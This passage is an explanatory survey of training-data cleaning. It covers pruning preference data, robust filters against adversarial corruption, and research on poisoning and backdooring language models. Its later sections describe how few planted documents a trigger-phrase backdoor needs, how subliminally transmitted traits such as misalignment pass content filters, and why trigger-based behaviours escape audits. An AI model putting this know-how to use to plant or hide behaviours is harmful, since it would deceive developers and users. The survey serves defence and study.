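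They explain this with entanglement, the largest overlap between one concept's direction and any other's. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. In a toy model, a concept with few training examples overlapped more with others, and adding examples reduced the overlap. If toxicity's direction overlaps less with others, an intervention can suppress toxicity with less damage to other abilities.

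The result supports keeping some toxic text only if developers will correct the model afterwards, because the uncorrected model is more toxic. The result is also weak evidence about deleting preference pairs, since it comes from a small model and concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text.

### Why the results differ

The number of rare examples left after pruning depends on the size of the data set. If one in 1,000 examples is of a rare kind, UltraFeedback contains about 60 of them, and keeping a random 10 percent of the data leaves about six. A set of 2,000 contains two, and keeping a random 10 percent leaves none 81 percent of the time. Pruning with a score that wrongly rates these examples as errors can remove all of them from either set. Large sets also contain many near-duplicates. In one experiment by Deng and colleagues, 3,000 selected pairs worked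 about as well as a set 20 times larger.

The best share of examples to keep also depends on model capacity. Gao and colleagues found that it rose from 64 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 percent for one with 14 billion. Scores from the smaller model were also less useful for choosing a larger model's data. What a model already knows may matter as much as its capacity. Feldman and Zhang's classifiers had to learn every rare kind from the training images, whereas a language model has learned most of its facts and skills before preference training begins. The preference studies above used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the best threshold for the largest current models.

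Finally, a benchmark can only reveal the loss of abilities that it tests. Suppose eight of the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2 concern a rare subject, and pruning lowers the win rate on them from 50 percent to zero. The overall win rate falls by half a percentage point, well within its standard error of about 1.8 points when the two sides are evenly matched. Gao and colleagues noticed the decline in mathematics because they ran a separate maths test. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), which tests how language models handle rare words, found that models perform much worse on rare words than on frequent ones, and that the differences between models are larger on the rare words.

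### A controlled pruning test

A developer can find out whether a pruning score works for a particular model and data set as follows:

1. **Set the final test aside.** Use separate validation questions to choose the score and threshold. If five thresholds are equally good and each result has an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the best of the five will look about two points better than it is. Validation questions can come from the same source as the final ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which scores training examples by their influence on harmful behaviour, calculated the scores with half of its test questions and got the same pattern on the full set.
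2. **Prune at several thresholds**, such as 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent. An improvement at 5 percent that disappears at 25 suggests that the score finds errors first and useful examples later.
3. **Remove the same number at random**, and train for the same number of steps. Repeat both versions with different random seeds. One pruned model will beat five random ones by luck one time in six. If three pruned models all beat five random ones, the chance is 1 in 56. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used 12 runs for each filtering experiment.
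4. **Score rare groups separately.** These should include difficult subjects, less common languages and dialects, and any group that the score removes unusually often. With 40 test questions, a group's accuracy can have a standard error of 8 points, so small groups need extra questions. With 400, the error is at most 2.5 points.
5. **Read a random sample of the removed examples**, and sort them into errors, disagreements, hard problems and rare cases. If a sample of 100 contains no useful examples, the true share is probably below 3 percent. In a deletion of 30,000 pairs, that could still be 900 useful ones.
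6. **Run the chosen version on the final test once**, next to the random and unpruned versions. If a rare group has lost accuracy, restore its examples and repeat the comparison on validation data, then use new test questions for the final result.

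## Removing planted or hidden corruption from training data

Most wrong labels get into a data set by accident, but someone who wants to change a model's behaviour can plant bad examples chosen to pass the developer's checks. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, assume an adversary who inspects all the data and replaces a share ε of it with anything. Huber's older model is milder, because whoever adds the bad values hasn't seen the good ones.

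### Why distance rules fail in many dimensions

A program can represent a text as a list of d numbers, or a point in d dimensions. Suppose the clean points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared deviations that average 1 each, so its distance is about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, that distance is about 100, and nearly all the clean points lie between 98 and 102 units from the centre.

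An adversary can place bad points 100 standard deviations from the mean, all in the same direction. A rule based on distance cannot reject them without rejecting much of the clean data. Yet if they make up 1 percent of the data, they shift the mean by 0.01 × 100, or one standard deviation. In general, a fraction ε of bad points in d dimensions can shift the mean by about ε√d standard deviations.

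Checking one coordinate at a time doesn't help either. If the direction runs equally through all 10,000 coordinates, each bad point is only one standard deviation out on each. Taking the median of each coordinate also fails, because the bad points raise each median by about 0.0127, and over 10,000 coordinates these errors combine to 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27, which is larger than the error of the mean.

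The harm depends on the bad points lying in a similar direction. If 10,000 bad points among a million lay at the same distance but in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and shift the mean by only about 0.01. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm can miss some outliers as long as it detects what they call a "conspiracy" of outliers that all err in roughly the same direction.

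### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

Corrupted points that together shift the mean also increase the variance. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie an average of about δ/ε away in that direction, which adds at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. In the example this is 1/0.01 = 100, compared with a variance of 1 for clean data. In small samples, outliers can escape detection by inflating the spread, but here the inflated spread makes them detectable.

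Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, used this to build an algorithm whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. It runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For normal data with a variance of 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

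1. Remove any points that are obviously too far from the rest.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is no more than about ε log(1/ε), stop and use the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, and look for a cutoff beyond which there are many more points than a normal curve allows.
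5. Remove the points beyond the cutoff and return to step 2.

In the example, the variance in the adversary's direction is about 100, so the analyst continues to step 4. The bad points lie 99 from the shifted mean along this direction. A cutoff of 7 meets the algorithm's condition and removes all the bad points and almost no clean ones.

In harder cases, filtering also removes some clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane note that insisting on removing only outliers is not feasible, but that the cutoff can ensure that at least two-thirds of the removed points are bad.

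The algorithm guarantees, with high probability, an error of at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε). For an ε of 1 percent, this is about 0.02 times the constant in any number of dimensions. Some error is unavoidable because an adversary can put the bad points two standard deviations from the mean, where they look like ordinary extremes. They shift the mean by 0.02 and add only 0.04 to the variance. More data would not remove this error, because two clean distributions whose means differ by about ε can produce exactly the same contaminated data.

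The guarantee also requires about d/ε² data points, before constants and logarithmic factors, which is 100 million in the example. With only a million points, even perfectly clean data would have a variance of about 1.2 in its most variable direction by chance alone. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that the 2016 algorithm needed too much data and computing time for high-dimensional use, and that a naive implementation often removed no outliers because many of its steps were too conservative. An adjusted version worked well on real data and could handle hundreds of dimensions.

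### Which assumptions training data meet

The filter works only if most of the data is clean, and in practice the corrupted fraction ε must be small. That assumption is plausible for text collected from many independent websites, but it fails if one compromised supplier or model produced the whole data set.

The analyst also has to know how much clean data varies, and nobody knows this for language-model data. Diakonikolas and colleagues have a version of the filter for normal data with an unknown covariance matrix, but it needs about d²/ε² points, or a trillion in the example. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the best possible error rises to about σ√ε, or 0.1σ when ε is 1 percent. Representations of text are also not normally distributed. Questions in a less common language may all lie in one direction, and the filter could remove them as if someone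 had planted them.

Heavy-tailed data make the cutoff harder to choose. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that a higher cutoff keeps more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence. In a smooth model without heavy tails, the damage is proportional to the square of the poison rate, so cutting the rate by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000. In one version of their heavy-tailed model, with a tail parameter of 3, the same cut reduces the damage by a factor of only about 16. The damage in their language models didn't follow the square law either. These results concern a model's general accuracy on clean text.

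Finally, the filter limits how much corrupted data can distort an average. Diakonikolas and Kane explain how to use it as a step in fitting other models, such as regressions, but a planted behaviour that appears only in rare situations can leave every average almost unchanged.

### How many planted documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much planted text it takes to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models, and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training data.

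The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

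A corrupted share of 0.00016 percent is far too small for the variance filter to detect. In the 10,000-dimensional example, it could shift the mean by at most 0.00016 standard deviations and would add 0.016 to the variance. The algorithm would stop at step 3, which is correct for estimating the mean but leaves the planted behaviour in place.

A low limit on the share of bad data therefore does not ensure that an attack will fail. A developer who tolerated one bad token (a piece of a word) in 100,000 would accept about 1,500 such documents in the largest model's data, six times as many as the attack needed. Filtering can still help if the attacker has few documents. Catching 60 percent of 250 documents leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work. But if the attacker can plant 25,000, a filter that catches 99 percent of them still leaves 250, which is enough.

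Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not establish whether they would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text weakened one of them. Later studies found different effects of model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted a preference for one name over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

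Sometimes the share of bad examples matters more than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a general fondness for a person, religion or country, and 2,000 bad examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A plausible reason is that many clean examples can counteract a general attitude, whereas clean text almost never contains a secret phrase and so doesn't teach the model a different response to it.

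### Traits that pass through filtered data

Bad data can also look harmless to someone who reads every example. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the procedure. A teacher model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then often names cats as its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour can also pass between models this way.

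Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, even if none of the examples is an outlier.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers when these instructions matched the ones in its training, but in 13 percent when the researchers left them out.

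Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference for dolphins passed from teacher to student through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when the text contradicted it. This evidence is limited to teachers and students of the same model, but the attitudes that Draganov and colleagues planted also passed between different model families, such as from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1.

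Draganov and colleagues tried eleven ways of cleaning their data. A judge model with a full description of the attack flagged at most 5.8 percent of the bad examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4.1 mini named the planted favourite after training on the cleaned data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
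|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10 percent at random | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Remove what the informed judge flags | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Spectral Signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, much like the variance filter, look for a direction in which a minority of the examples stands out. In this experiment the biased teacher wrote all the examples, so there was no clean majority to compare them with. The failure therefore doesn't show that such methods are useless against a small group of planted examples.

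Influence estimates rank examples by their effect on a chosen behaviour, regardless of how the text looks. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested them on number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* With one model, removing the highest-ranked examples worked well against a preference for dogs but much less well against a preference for elephants. With another, removing whole examples by rank had no clear effect for two of three animals. Ignoring individual tokens during training worked better, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many examples. The researchers could not explain why the results varied so much, and developers must know which trait to look for before they can use the method.

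Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, removed that requirement by examining changes in the student's weights. The developer has the same teacher generate several different data sets, trains a copy of the student on each, and compares the weight changes. The skills learned should vary with the task, while a hidden trait should appear to about the same extent every time.

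Suppose four data sets move the student by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units toward a trait, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 units toward a skill. The average change is 1 unit toward the trait and 6 toward the skill, so the trait is hard to see. Dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill. This method detects directions in which the changes vary too little, unlike the variance filter, which detects directions in which the data vary too much.

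The developer then exaggerates the change in that direction and watches how the model's answers differ. Egan and colleagues recovered hidden animal preferences this way and could suppress them with almost no loss of skill. But the calculation produces a direction even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret it. The method can also fail if the trait helps with the tasks or varies between data sets.

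### Screening data with persona vectors

Developers can also check whether an example would push a model towards a trait they already worry about. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, and a program can extract it from a description of the trait in ordinary language. To screen data, Chen and colleagues proposed this score in 2025:

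score = v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

Here v is the persona vector, and a is the model's average activation for an answer to the same prompt. Suppose v represents sycophancy, or excessive flattery, and a training answer that praises a poor business plan has a projection of 3 on v. If the model's own answer has a projection of 1, the score is 2, and training on the example would make the model more flattering. If the model's own answer also has a projection of 3, the score is 0, because the example is no more flattering than what the model already writes. Chen and colleagues found that the score flagged some harmful examples that a judge model had missed.

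Later results support the method for known traits. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on data with larger shifts along an "evil" vector produced more of that trait. *DataShield* (2026) used a similar score to rank apparently harmless data by compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones preserved their safety.

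*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested the score on four data sets, each made up of half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the trained models less "evil" in every case. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence estimates. At those speeds, scoring a data set the size of UltraFeedback would take about two and a half hours instead of 20. A slower method that combines persona vectors with influence estimates removed the trait most effectively.

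The main weakness is that someone has to choose the traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which screened data with eight persona vectors, points out that such a screen cannot flag a problem nobody anticipated. It is also unclear how well these screens would detect subliminal data. Weckbecker and colleagues cite evidence that number sequences transmit a trait through a direction of this kind. But when Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce their attack by shifting the teacher's activations along such a direction, the trait usually transferred only weakly, even though the resulting text expressed the trait openly.

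### Records of origin and tests of the trained model

Planted examples can pass every content check, so a developer also needs to know where each training example came from. The record should include the website or supplier, the date of collection and, for generated text, the model that wrote it. If one document turns out to be planted, the developer can remove everything from the same source without recognizing the other bad documents. The developer can also use the record to limit how much any unvetted source contributes. With a limit of 50 documents per source, an attacker who needs 250 has to control at least five sources.

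When a teacher model generates the training data, the developer can test the teacher before using its output. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that testing the teacher and tracking the data's origin may still work where content filters fail. Testing the teacher is especially useful for subliminal traits, because the teacher may openly show a trait that is hidden in the numbers it generates.

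The trained model needs testing too, but the available tests are unreliable. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourite things, a judge model flagged every evaluation of a model with a planted attitude, but also 30 percent of evaluations of clean models. At those rates, if one model in 100 had a planted attitude, only about 3 percent of flagged models would have one. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely distinguished these models from clean ones.

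Direct questions worked much less well when the attitude appeared only in response to a trigger. An auditor who does not know the trigger may never use it, so a clean test result is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. A developer can exclude an untrusted source without knowing the trigger, but this also removes any rare and useful examples from that source.
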